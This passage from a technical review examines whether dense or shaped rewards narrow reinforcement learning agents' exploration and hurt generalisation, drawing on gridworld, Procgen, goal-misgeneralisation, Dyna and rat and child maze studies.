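If a designer adds a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state, the order of the states remains the same. The bonus for a step between two such states becomes

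γ(Φ(s′) + c) − (Φ(s) + c) = F + (γ − 1)c

The reward for each of these steps therefore changes by (γ − 1)c. Since γ is below 1, a positive c lowers the reward and a negative c raises it. The reward for the final step changes by −c, as does the discounted total for any completed episode, so the best policy is unaffected.

The agent's early behaviour can change completely, however. Here are the bonuses for two moves from cell 2 of the corridor, with γ now at 0.9:

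| Move from cell 2 | c = −2 | c = 0 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward to cell 3 | 0.32 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Back to cell 1 | 0.14 | −0.06 | −0.26 |

Moving forward is better by 0.18 in every column. Suppose all Q-values start at zero. With c = 2, the value of either move falls below zero once the agent tries it, so the agent switches to the other. With c = −2, the value of either move rises above zero, so the agent repeats whichever it tried first, even if that was stepping back. With c = 0, the agent repeats forward moves but not backward ones. The three rewards are equally dense and point towards the same goal, but c = 2 encourages the agent to try new actions and c = −2 discourages it, so how often an agent is rewarded does not determine how widely it explores.

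Müller and Kudenko turned this into a rule for choosing the constant. A first try raises an action's Q-value if the total reward for the step is greater than (1 − γ) times the starting Q-value, and lowers it if the total is smaller. They want steps to a higher potential to land above this threshold and all other steps below it. If Q₀ is the starting value and r the task's ordinary reward per step, the constant that removes the mismatch is

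c = r / (1 − γ) − Q₀

They illustrate the problem on a 25×25 grid, where the agent has to reach the opposite corner. The potential was V*, the return of the best policy from each state. Ng and colleagues had suggested approximating V*, because using it exactly makes all the correct state values zero under shaping. The best action in each cell then earns exactly zero and every other action earns less. Even with this guidance, agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 training steps. With Q-values starting at zero, the agent learned fast but took much longer to settle, because a good action it had found was tied with actions it had never tried. Starting the Q-values 0.01 on the pessimistic side of zero solved this.

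In the main experiment, Müller and Kudenko based the potential on the number of moves to the goal, which is a perfect guide in an empty grid. They set γ to 0.95 and epsilon to 0.05, limited episodes to 250 steps, and trained for 250,000 steps, with five runs per setting. They tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1. With a reward only at the goal, the formula gives constants of 1, 0 and −1 for these values. In each case, the agent learned the best route quickly with the matching constant and made no progress with the others.

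They then replaced the goal reward with a reward of −1 for each step. The best route is the same, but the constant that matches a starting value of zero is now −20. This adds 20 to the reward for the step that ends an episode, including when the episode times out. Some agents kept returning to the cell where an earlier episode had timed out. Runs with the matching constant either converged very quickly or did not converge at all. Some runs with a mismatched constant started to improve towards the end. Müller and Kudenko attribute this to the step penalty making the starting values optimistic and exploration more systematic.

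The rule is meant to avoid what Müller and Kudenko call excessive exploration, but the experiment measured the length of the agent's route, not how many cells it had visited. When the constant is right, an agent has to find the correct move in a cell only once before the greedy policy repeats it. An agent with optimistic starting values also tries the other moves, which takes longer but teaches it about more of the grid.

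Results for neural networks are mixed. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley with a penalty of 1 per step, Q-learning with a neural network did best when the shift added 1 to the reward at each step, as the formula predicts if the small starting values are ignored. But when Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave PPO agents a smaller field of view on the walled grid, 3 of 10 runs with a potential based on the shortest route got stuck in loops and never learned. They suspected the cause was that the negative potential gave a small bonus for each step without progress. Adding 1 to the potential turned the bonus into a penalty, yet 2 of 10 new runs still never learned. With the sparse reward, all ten runs learned.

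### Skipping half of a maze

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Pacchiano et al., 2022) proves that shaping can speed up learning by letting the agent ignore parts of its environment. In the paper's example, the agent starts in the middle of a maze and the goal is at one end. An agent that explores systematically has to search nearly the whole maze if it has no hint about where the goal is, but it can skip half the maze if it has a good one.

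Gupta and colleagues modify UCBVI, an algorithm that counts the outcomes of its actions, builds a model from the counts and plans with it, using a count-based exploration bonus. They give it a rough estimate of the best achievable return from each state. In the simplest case, this estimate is never too high and is too low by at most a factor of β. The modified algorithm gives smaller exploration bonuses to states with low estimates and caps its own value for each state at β times the estimate. This is shaping in a loose sense. A designer might put the same kind of information into a potential, but here it changes the bonuses and the planning, so the invariance theorem does not apply.

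Suppose the agent can collect 10 from the start if it heads for the goal, but only 8 if it first steps into the wrong half and has to come back. With β at 1.2, the cap on the agent's value for the wrong step is at most 9.6. Its value for the correct direction, which the bonus keeps optimistic, is very likely to stay at 10 or above. Once the agent has tried the wrong step often enough to bring its value down to the cap, it stops taking that step and never again visits the states it can reach only that way. If β is 1.5, the cap may be as high as 12, and the agent may have to keep exploring the wrong half.

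The theorem is about regret, the total reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the beginning. For states the agent can rule out, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. The rest grows faster, with the square root of the number of episodes, and depends on how many states remain. Regret can therefore be much lower if the estimate rules out most of the maze.

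Gupta and colleagues tested this on an open grid, a single corridor and a double corridor with the goal on one side. They made the estimates by randomly distorting the correct values. The shaped algorithm had the lowest regret on all three, and the cap contributed more than the scaled bonuses. The gain was much larger in the double corridor, where the agent could skip one side entirely, than in the single corridor, where all exploration led the same way. Very poor estimates slowed learning in the corridors.

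In the double corridor, the shaped agent learns faster because it stops visiting one side, so it also learns little about that side. Regret on a fixed task does not measure this loss of coverage. If a test moved the start to the far end of the neglected corridor, the unshaped agent would have much more relevant experience. Gupta and colleagues did not run such a test, so their study shows that good guidance can narrow exploration, but not that this harms generalisation.

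The effect also depends on the layout and on how good the guidance is. A single corridor has no irrelevant region for the agent to skip, and poor guidance lets the agent rule out very little.

### States the agent never visited

By the invariance theorem, the best action under shaping is also the best action under the original reward in every state, including those the agent never enters. But the theorem applies to the correct Q-values, and the values in the agent's table may be far from them. It therefore does not guarantee that the agent will act correctly in states it has never entered.

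Suppose the five-cell corridor has a side room off cell 2, and the agent learned the way to the goal without ever entering that room. Its Q-values there are still zero, so if a test starts the agent in the room and allows no further learning, it moves at random. The potential doesn't help, because the agent picks actions from its Q-table and makes no use of rewards during the test.

If the agent can keep learning and still receives shaping rewards, the potential becomes useful again. As long as the potential covers the side room, the agent receives a bonus for its first step towards the exit and can find its way out faster than an equally unfamiliar agent with only the sparse reward. A dense reward may therefore leave the agent knowing less about the room but also help it learn the way out.

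This advantage depends on what has changed. If the goal moves and the designer keeps the old potential, the best policy for the new task is still the best under shaping, because the theorem holds for any potential. But the bonuses now lead to the old goal, so an agent that follows them may take longer to find the new one than an agent without shaping. A new wall can cause a similar problem if the potential still measures distance through a gap that the wall has closed. The Minecraft study discussed below also uses potential-based rewards, and the theorem does not establish how well its agents perform in mazes they have not seen.

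## A small grid with a new starting point at test

An agent that has never entered a side room moves at random when a test starts it there. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of failure on an open 5 × 5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in the top left corner, (0, 0), and the goal is in the top right corner, (4, 0), so the best route is four steps along the top row. At test, the agent starts in the bottom left corner, (0, 4), eight steps from the same goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a penalty of 0.04. The reward is in effect sparse, because the penalty is the same everywhere and so doesn't indicate which way to go.

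Jiang and colleagues mainly compared two agents that learned a table of Q-values with the same update rule. One used epsilon-greedy exploration. The other had a count-based exploration bonus and always took the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

Here t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and c sets the size of the bonus. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, with 100 separate trials per setting. For the test, the agent stopped exploring and followed its greedy policy.

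Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training start. From the new start, the epsilon-greedy agent did worse and varied more from trial to trial than the count-based agent, which reliably found the best route. A greedy policy on this grid either reaches the goal or loops until time runs out. The best return from the new start is 1.72, and looping for the full 250 steps would give −10, so a few looping trials are enough to lower the average sharply.

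Jiang and colleagues also tried a policy-gradient agent and Sarsa(λ), a method related to Q-learning that updates many steps along a path at once.

| Agent | Settings tried | Result from the new start |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, epsilon-greedy | epsilon from 0 to 0.9 (best: 0.9) | worst, with the highest variance |
| Policy gradient | randomness bonus from 0 to 0.9 (best: 0.1) | better |
| Sarsa(λ), epsilon-greedy | epsilon from 0 to 0.9 (higher was better) | better still, but variable |
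| Q-learning, count-based bonus | c from 5 to 50 (best: 45) | best, with almost no variance |

The comparison uses the setting with the highest test return for each agent. A designer who doesn't know the test in advance can't choose settings this way, so the results overstate how well all the agents would perform. Epsilon-greedy Q-learning probably benefits most from this choice, because its test return depended heavily on epsilon, but it still came last.

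In a second experiment, the dynamics changed at test instead of the starting cell. The agent trained on a 7 × 7 grid without wind, always starting from (0, 3), with the goal at (4, 2). At test it started from the same cell, but wind blew it two cells down with a probability of 40%. The results were similar, though every agent did worse and varied more. This is largely the same test as before, since the wind pushes the agent into cells it had little reason to visit in training, and heading for the goal is still a good policy there.

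### Why the table fails away from the top row

The agent uses a table instead of a neural network, so it can't have misread an unfamiliar image. But a correct entry for one cell doesn't help it in another. The epsilon-greedy agent has already learned the way from the top left corner, so to pass the test it only needs to walk up four cells to its old starting point. However, it never needed the table entries for those four cells in training.

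Jiang and colleagues support this with a known bound on the number of steps Q-learning needs to get every Q-value approximately right. The bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the share of steps the agent spends on its least-visited state-action pair. The cells on the top row form a smaller problem with a much higher μ, so the agent can act perfectly there while the rest of its Q-values are wrong. The bound assumes a fixed way of exploring and a task without episodes, so it explains the pattern but doesn't predict the scores.

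An epsilon-greedy agent may reach the bottom row very rarely. Suppose epsilon is 0.1 and the greedy policy follows the top row and points back to it from every other cell. To go straight from the top row to the bottom row, the agent has to move down four times in a row, against the greedy policy each time. The probability of this is 0.025⁴, or about one in 2.6 million, compared with 0.25⁴, or one in 256, for an agent that moves at random. In a thousand episodes of four or five steps, the epsilon-greedy agent has about 5,000 chances to start such a descent, so it would make one in about one trial out of 500. Routes with detours make reaching the bottom row slightly more likely.

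But too few visits can't be the whole explanation, because the best epsilon in the experiment was 0.9. At that setting, the probability of four non-greedy moves in a row is about one in 390, nearly as high as under random movement. The agent would have reached the bottom row many times, and it still did far worse than the count-based agent.

The step size may be part of the reason. It starts at 0.05 and shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so by step 10,000 one visit closes only 1/2,000 of the gap between the old estimate and the new one. Q-learning also passes value back by only one cell per update, so the agent must visit every cell between the bottom row and the goal many times before the bottom row's Q-values are accurate. Until then, if the Q-values start at zero, the step cost lowers an action's value slightly each time the agent tries it, so the greedy policy there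 favours whichever action the agent has tried least.

An agent that tries all actions about equally often avoids most of this distortion, and the best count-based agent came close to doing so. With c at 45, an action it has tried 100 times by step 10,000 gets a bonus of about 13.7, while Q-values can't exceed 2. Even an action worth 2 more than another would get only about 37% more tries. Reward therefore had very little influence on where the agent that did best at test went in training.

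Sarsa(λ) gives further evidence that performance doesn't depend only on visits. It used the same epsilon-greedy exploration as the worst agent but did better, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the way it learns. When it reaches the goal after a long detour, it can update the cells along the detour immediately, whereas Q-learning has to revisit them repeatedly. The count-based agent still did better than Sarsa(λ), so better exploration seems to help independently of the learning method.

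### Agents with sparse rewards narrow their search too

Even without dense rewards, epsilon-greedy exploration left much of the table unreliable for these agents. A sparse reward keeps an agent searching widely only until it has found the goal and learned a way there. On the 5 × 5 grid, a randomly moving agent takes about 95 steps on average to first reach the goal, enough to visit much of the grid. Once it has learned the route and epsilon is low, an episode takes little more than four steps.

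A trail of small rewards along the top row would concentrate the agent's visits there sooner, so reward density mainly changes how long the broad search lasts. On a grid this small, the difference may be a few episodes. In the gridworld with 13 moves to the goal, the search lasted about 200 episodes with dense rewards and 67 million with sparse ones. The longer search helps at test only if the agent retains something from it.

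An agent can also learn to reach the main goal without learning much about the rest of the environment. On a four-room grid in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with a novelty bonus was the best at reaching the main goal. But when goals were chosen at random during testing, only two methods could reach them, and both had practised with many different goals in training. The other agents may therefore have failed partly because they lacked practice with other goals, and not only because they had missed some cells.

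### From tables to neural networks

A neural network can apply what it learned in other states to a state the agent has never visited, but it may carry over the wrong thing. Jiang and colleagues explain this with a simplified version of *bigfish*, a game in which the agent is a fish that eats smaller fish and dies if it touches a bigger one. In training, it can swim up to reach a small fish quickly, or go down and to the right to reach another, which takes longer. An agent that explores little repeats the first route, and in that experience "swim up" and "avoid the big fish" lead to the same actions. If a test puts a big fish above the agent, swimming up kills it. An agent that had also tried the longer route would know what to do, because the training and test situations lead to the same state one step later.

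*Bad Habits* (2023) describes the same problem more generally. An agent that keeps to certain paths may learn correlations that hold only on those paths, and the resulting habits fail when it takes other paths. *Breaking Habits* (2025) uses the term "out-of-trajectory" generalisation for the ability to cope with other paths through the same environment, as distinct from coping with new rewards, observations or dynamics. The new start on the 5 × 5 grid tests this ability.

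Jiang and colleagues built a method called EDE to see whether exploration helps in larger environments. It trains several output layers on top of one network and gives a bonus to actions on which their estimates disagree, since disagreement suggests the agent still has something to learn. They tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels, where the agent has to play levels it didn't train on. EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the same kind of learner without the extra exploration, but it took about 2.4 times as long to run.

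This is weaker evidence than the grid experiment, because better exploration can also help an agent master its training levels, and a network that plays those better will often play new ones better too. Exploring more was also not enough by itself, since two methods whose bonuses did not separate what the agent could still learn from unavoidable randomness did worse than DQN, a standard version of Q-learning with a neural network.

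### More exploration can make the values less accurate

The new start on the 5 × 5 grid is a reachable change, one the agent could have met in training. The main experiment in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) tested unreachable changes, which are harder, on a grid with four rooms connected by narrow doorways. The agent trained on 200 layouts that differed in the agent's starting position and direction, the goal and the doorways. The test used 200 other layouts with new doorways and goals. The agent could see the whole grid, including the goal, and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise.

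Explore-Go is the method that coped with a new background colour on the cross-shaped grid. In the four rooms, it starts training episodes with up to 50 steps of pure exploration. The agent then tries to solve the task from wherever it ends up, as if the episode had started there, and learns the task only from this second part. There is no exploration phase at test.

Explore-Go improved results on the 200 test layouts with both DQN and PPO. However, the agent discarded about 25 steps of exploration per episode, so it learned more slowly for the same number of environment steps, and PPO performed worse on the training layouts. PPO also needed a second agent to do the exploring.

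Weltevrede and colleagues also compared Explore-Go with simpler ways of exploring more. In one, taken from EDE, 50 copies of the agent explored with different strengths throughout training. The agent tried a larger share of the possible states and actions than with Explore-Go, but it did worse on the test layouts. In another, they raised the weight of the exploration bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. This also increased coverage compared with standard DQN, but the agent again did worse at test than with Explore-Go.

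The difference seems to come from the accuracy of the Q-values. The researchers could calculate the correct value of every state in the training layouts, so they could measure the error in the agents' estimates. Explore-Go's values were much more accurate than those of the agents that only explored more. An exploring agent may enter a side room, take one step there and leave. To update the value of that step, it uses the highest Q-value in the next cell, which may be a guess that the agent has never checked. Under Explore-Go, the agent has to get to the goal from the side room, so it finds out whether its estimates are right.

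Two smaller experiments fit this explanation. When Weltevrede and colleagues added a few random moves to an ordinary DQN agent's training data, its test results improved slightly, although its values became less accurate. When they let the Explore-Go agent learn from its exploration steps as well, its values became less accurate and its test results fell. So extra states can help even when their values are inaccurate, but they help more when the values are accurate. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully separated the effects of coverage and accuracy.

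Explore-Go also helped in a maze that the agent saw in first person. The agent trained with four goal positions and was tested with 14. On two simulated robot tasks, the gain was small and uncertain when the agent received exact positions as numbers. When it had to work from images, the gain was clear on only one of the tasks.

Related evidence comes from agents that learn by copying people and receive no rewards. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) compares human demonstrators who had full information about a task with others who had only part of it. The second group explored more of the possible states to make up for the missing information. When a robot had to insert pegs into holes, policies trained on the second group's demonstrations did better with new peg shapes. The demonstrations may have differed in other ways too, but the benefit of broad experience doesn't seem to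 depend on a particular reward or learning rule.

### The cheese that was always in the corner

Exploration can't help an agent learn about something that never varies in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a Procgen game in which a mouse searches a maze for cheese and is rewarded only for reaching it. The mouse trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, but the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and ran to the top right corner.

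The agent on the 5 × 5 grid failed differently, because it hadn't learned how to get to the goal from its new start. The mouse could still solve mazes, but it used this ability to go to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call the grid agent's kind of failure a failure of capability generalisation and the mouse's kind goal misgeneralisation.

Wider exploration of the same mazes would probably not have prevented it. A mouse that visited every cell of all 100,000 mazes would still have found cheese only in the corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the top right corner" earn the same reward in every maze, so the reward does not favour either rule. The training mazes needed to vary in where the cheese was, and the mouse could not move the cheese itself.

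Langosco and colleagues varied the training levels by placing the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and they made the region larger in steps. Test performance improved, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Less variety was needed in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on the usual levels often ran past a coin placed elsewhere, but moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this.

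Reward density is relevant here even without shaping. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals partly because agents can reach these more often than the real one. In one of their games, the agent needs keys to open chests and gets a reward only for opening a chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. At test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely went out of its way to collect keys it could never use, as if each key carried a reward.

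The cheese experiment shows that an agent trained without dense rewards can still fail in a changed environment. It doesn't show that dense rewards are harmless, because Langosco and colleagues changed the variety of the training levels, not the density of the reward. Jiang and colleagues and Weltevrede and colleagues varied how the agent explored. None of these studies trained otherwise identical agents with dense and sparse rewards and compared them at test. Their results support the claim that narrow experience leads to poor generalisation, but leave open whether dense rewards make the experience narrower.

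*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) later tested how much variety is enough. It used a new version of the cheese maze, in which the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and varied the share of training levels that had the cheese somewhere else. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse kept running to the corner until this share reached about 10%. One reason is that a mouse that ignores the cheese loses little return when the cheese is rarely outside the corner. If the highest possible return in a level is 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average.

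Some methods choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and what the agent currently gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it isn't, so these methods keep returning to the rare levels where the mouse makes this mistake. In the cheese maze, all the methods tested worked when the cheese was outside the corner in only 1% of levels, and some worked with even fewer.

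However, the methods depend on accurate estimates of regret. In a game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own past attempts. The methods also have no level to bring back if the cheese never moves in any training level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues addressed this by letting the method edit levels as well as choose them. This worked even when the cheese moved in none of the starting levels, as long as the edits could move it.

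## Mazes whose known route is blocked: rats, planning agents and children

In the corridor with a side door, an agent that had learned to walk right kept pushing against a new wall. Psychologists gave rats this kind of test decades before Q-learning existed. The rat learns a route to food, then the experimenter blocks the route and records what the rat does instead and how long it takes.

While the route is open, an animal that has memorised a series of turns behaves just like one that knows where the food is, but blocking the route can reveal the difference. However, an animal that recovers may either have known another route from exploring the maze earlier or have searched for one after the usual route failed. The argument against dense rewards rests on the assumption that recovery depends on prior knowledge, so an agent that has seen less of the maze should cope worse. If searching works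 well enough, narrow exploration in training may have little effect on how well the agent recovers.

### What rats learn before there is any food

The psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik showed in 1930 that rats can learn a maze without a reward. They didn't block any routes, but changed when the food appeared. Hungry rats ran through a maze once a day. A graph of the results in *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, a teaching handout, covers 22 days and three groups:

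- rats that found food at the end every day;
- rats that never found food;
- rats that found food only from day 11.

On day 12, after finding food only once, the rats in the last group did as well as those that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze*. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the earlier runs but had no reason to use it until there was food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

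A basic Q-learning agent could not match the rats, because its Q-values would all still be zero at the start of day 11. To do so, an agent has to store something besides the values of its actions, such as which places lead to which.

Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, built agents that do this. In the simplest version of their method, the agent keeps a table M(s, s′, a) of how often it expects to visit state s′ after taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. It separately records the reward R(s′) it has found in each state, and combines the two:

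Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, s′, a) R(s′)

The sum runs over all states s′. Exploring a maze without rewards fills in M but leaves every Q-value at zero. Once the agent finds a reward and records it in R, the Q-values of all the actions that lead there rise together. Menezes and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks and tested the agents in a copy of a 14-unit maze of the kind Tolman used. Agents that had first explored for 50 trials without a reward learned to reach the rewarded goal faster than agents that had not explored beforehand.

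The agents benefited most from exploration when each unrewarded trial ended where the reward would later appear. Random wandering helped less, as did exploration that ended at a wrong location. Part of the advantage over random wandering may come from the procedure, since agents whose trials ended at the future goal also replayed the experience of staying there. But Menezes and colleagues cite an older experiment in which rats showed the same pattern. One-way doors, which kept the agents from retracing their steps, also made exploration more useful. State coverage is therefore an incomplete measure of how well exploration prepares an agent for a later task.

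This kind of agent adapts quickly if the reward moves, because only R is out of date. It adapts more slowly to a blocked passage, because M still predicts visits to the cells beyond the wall and the agent has to correct those predictions through new experience.

### Rats at a blocked alley

In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) trained 56 rats to cross a round table, run through a walled alley and follow a path with several right-angled turns to a food box. By the end of the fourth day, each rat had made the whole trip five times. On the fifth day, the researchers blocked the alley and set up 18 new paths leading away from the table. One of them, path 6, ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been.

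Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Of the other 53, 19 rats (36%) ran to the end of path 6. If they had chosen at random among the 12 full-length paths, only four or five would have done so. The two paths closest to the old route drew 9%. Tolman and colleagues suspected that the rats that didn't take path 6 had trained too little to learn where the food was. They thought it unlikely that too much training had fixed these rats on the old route, because so few of them had stayed near it.

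The experiment became a classic demonstration that rats have a mental map, but later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce it. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews 13 published studies, including the original, which describe 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and humans. Subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they favoured paths next to the old route, and in 26% they had no preference. Some of the positive results are also weak. One came from four blind rats, and another did not reappear later in the same study.

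The original experiment also had flaws. The only light in the room was a lamp behind the food box, so the rats may simply have run towards it. Tolman and colleagues argued against this because few rats took the two paths on either side of path 6, where the light looked much the same. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, repeated the experiment with humans, who according to Duvelle and Grieves relied heavily on the position of a visual cue. But across all the experiments in the review, subjects rarely followed the light. Tolman and colleagues also left out of their analysis six shorter paths that led away from the food. If a rat took one of these first, the researchers counted its next choice instead.

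These problems weaken the evidence that the rats knew a direct way to the food, but they matter less for whether the rats could give up a route that no longer worked. The rats all took at least 85 seconds to settle on a path, and about three and a half minutes on average. In that time they returned to the blocked alley, walked around the edge of the table and ran a foot or so down several paths before turning back. They had learned only one route from the table to the food, yet they began to search when it failed. The experiment could not show whether their search would have succeeded, because the researchers had removed the food box.

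### A planning agent meets a block and a shortcut

Richard Sutton applied the blocking test to reinforcement learning agents in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. He tested three versions of a system called Dyna, which learns a model of the maze by recording where each action led and what reward it gave. After each real step, the agent takes ten imaginary ones. For each one, it picks a state and an action, looks up the result in its model and updates its estimates as if it had really moved.

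Dyna-Q uses this method to update a table of Q-values. Dyna-Q+ does the same but adds an exploration bonus to the reward in each update:

bonus = c √n

Here c is a small constant and n is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, so an action ignored for 10,000 steps gets ten times the bonus of one ignored for 100. The count-based bonus on the 5 × 5 grid shrank each time the agent tried an action. Sutton's bonus grows back while an action goes untried, which leads the agent to recheck old knowledge. The bonus also enters the imaginary updates, which can spread its effect across the maze and draw the agent to a neglected corner many steps away.

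The third version, Dyna-AHC, keeps one value for each state and a separate strength for each action. It strengthens an action when the result is better than expected and weakens it when the result is worse.

In the blocking test, a short route to the goal was open for 1,000 steps. Sutton then closed it, opened a longer one and let the agents continue for another 2,000 steps. In the shortcut test, only a long route was open for the first 3,000 steps. Sutton then opened a shorter one and left the long one open. In both tests, the agents were rewarded only for reaching the goal. The results of the blocking test are averages over 50 runs.

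| System | After the short route closed | After a shortcut opened |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-AHC | earned almost no further reward | kept to the long route |
| Dyna-Q | found the other route after about 800 steps | kept to the long route |
| Dyna-Q+ | found the other route after about 800 steps | found the shortcut |

Dyna-Q recovered from the block without an exploration bonus, although the Q-learning agent in the corridor got stuck at the wall. The difference is probably due to how Dyna-Q treats untried actions. In its model, an untried action gives no reward and leaves the agent where it is. In the corridor, where moving right from cell 2 is worth 0.9, the imaginary updates would give the untried door a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because in the model the agent stays in cell 2 and then walks to the goal. For the plain Q-learning agent, the door's value was zero.

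Once the wall appears, a step to the right also leaves the agent in cell 2. Each push to the right, real or imagined, then lowers the value of "right" by 5%. The door's value also falls, but more slowly, because the agent is not actually trying the door. After a few pushes, "right" has a lower value than the door, so the agent tries the door.

Sutton does not explain why Dyna-AHC failed, but a possible reason is its update rule. When a push fails, the agent weakens that action by an amount proportional to the state's current value. Each failed push also lowers that value, so the corrections shrink and may become negligible before the agent stops preferring the old action.

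An agent needs a different kind of exploration to find a shortcut, because the old route still works and nothing prompts it to search. Sutton and Barto discuss this in a textbook passage reprinted in *Worksheet 9* (2019). Dyna-Q's model contains no shortcut, so the more the agent plans, the less likely it is to step towards one. Epsilon-greedy exploration rarely takes the agent far enough from its usual route to find one.

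The bonus that solved this problem also made Dyna-Q+ earn reward at a slightly lower rate before the shortcut opened, because the agent kept retrying actions it had already learned were inferior. In a maze that never changes, it would eventually do worse than Dyna-Q. Sutton suggested that another learning process could adjust the size of the bonus to how often the environment changes.

All three agents had the same sparse reward and usually learned the short route before it was blocked, so reward density can't explain why only two of them recovered. They may have known different amounts about the rest of the maze, which Sutton did not measure. But the corridor example shows that how an agent handles a failed action can matter even if the agent has never seen the other route.

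### Children following a trail of apples

In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) designed a blocking test that does vary the density of the reward. They wanted to compare children with reinforcement learning agents in DeepMind Lab, a program that shows three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. Children move through the maze with a hand-built controller that lets them take the same four actions as an agent.

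Kosoy and colleagues start from the premise that dense rewards give agents less incentive to explore and can therefore lead to poor generalisation. They cite no evidence for this premise where they state it. They wanted to know whether dense rewards affect children in the same way. If children were less prone to the problem, their behaviour might suggest better ways to design agents.

Each child goes through two mazes, with three phases in each. In the dense condition, the phases are:

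1. The child follows a trail of apples that leads to the goal.
2. The apples are gone, but the goal is in the same place, and the child has to find it again.
3. The main route is blocked from the start, and the child has to reach the goal another way.

Children in the sparse condition have no apples in the first phase but go through the same second and third phases. The apples resemble the breadcrumbs on the helpful trail in the gridworld because they mark a good route to the right goal.

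Kosoy and colleagues predicted that children and agents who had followed the apples would go directly to the goal in the first phase, find it faster in the second and take longer in the third, compared with those in the sparse condition. They thought some agents might never find the goal in the third phase, because they would keep trying to exploit the old route instead of exploring again.

The researchers planned to test 60 children aged 4 to 6 and were still collecting data when they wrote the paper. In the data collected by then, children with apples were less likely to explore, as predicted, but they did no worse when the route was blocked, contrary to the third prediction. The paper doesn't give figures for either result or the number of children tested, so readers can't tell how large a disadvantage could have gone undetected.

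It also reports no agent results for this experiment. The appendix nevertheless describes the children's recovery as a case where agents behave differently, but this compares data on children with a prediction about agents. (The later Minecraft study, a machine-learning reinterpretation of Tolman's work, did train agents with sparse and dense rewards.)

Another problem is that the main text and the appendix describe the comparison group differently. In the main text, children in the sparse condition had a goal to find in the first phase but no apples to guide them, and a separate condition had no goal. The appendix lists only two conditions, and its "sparse" group explored a maze with no goal. Such a maze has no reward, so this would not be a sparse reward in the usual sense.

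If the appendix is right, children in the apple group had normally reached the goal twice before the block, and the others only once. The apple group would have had more practice reaching the goal, while the other group had seen more of the maze. These advantages could cancel out, so equal results in the third phase would not prove that exploring the maze was useless. The groups would also have had different tasks in the first phase, with one following a trail to a goal and the other wandering freely. The apples might therefore not be the only reason the apple group explored less.

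Later publications don't settle the matter. In an abstract for a 2020 cognitive science conference, Kosoy and colleagues wrote that they had tested 60 children aged 4 to 6 with dense and sparse rewards and compared their moves with those of a search algorithm and a curiosity-driven agent, but they gave no results. A September 2020 blog post by Kosoy, Collins and Chan reports only on free exploration and lists a comparison with reinforcement learning agents as a next step. The same group's *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) is about how children work out cause and effect, not mazes. The final figures for the apple experiment appear to be unpublished, so the finding still rests on a brief remark about incomplete data.

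### Children who explored more beforehand

Another experiment in the 2020 paper had no apples and looked at differences between children. Children aged 4 and 5 first explored a maze for three minutes without a goal. They then had to find a "gummy" in the same maze, and after that they had to find it again with the most direct route blocked. Kosoy and colleagues sorted the children into three groups by how much they had explored at first. Slides from a workshop talk by Kosoy and colleagues give the size of each group:

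| Group | Children | Share of maze explored | Average steps to the gummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low explorers | 9 | 22% | 95 |
| Medium explorers | 10 | 44% | 89 |
| High explorers | 11 | 71% | 66 |

The high explorers reached the gummy in about 30% fewer steps than the low explorers. The low and medium groups differed little, even though the medium group had seen twice as much of the maze. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that children build a mental model of the maze as they explore and use it to find the goal.

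However, nobody assigned the children to explore more or less, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The slides mention that children find fine motor control difficult. A child who was good with the controller would cover more of the maze in three minutes and might also waste fewer steps reaching the gummy, even without remembering the layout.

Kosoy and colleagues found no correlation between how much a child had explored and how many steps the child took once the direct route was blocked. This fits the preliminary result with the apples, since in both experiments children who had seen less of the maze did no worse after the block. But with 30 children, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, and a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 nearly two times out of three. So prior exploration may have helped somewhat without producing a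 significant correlation.

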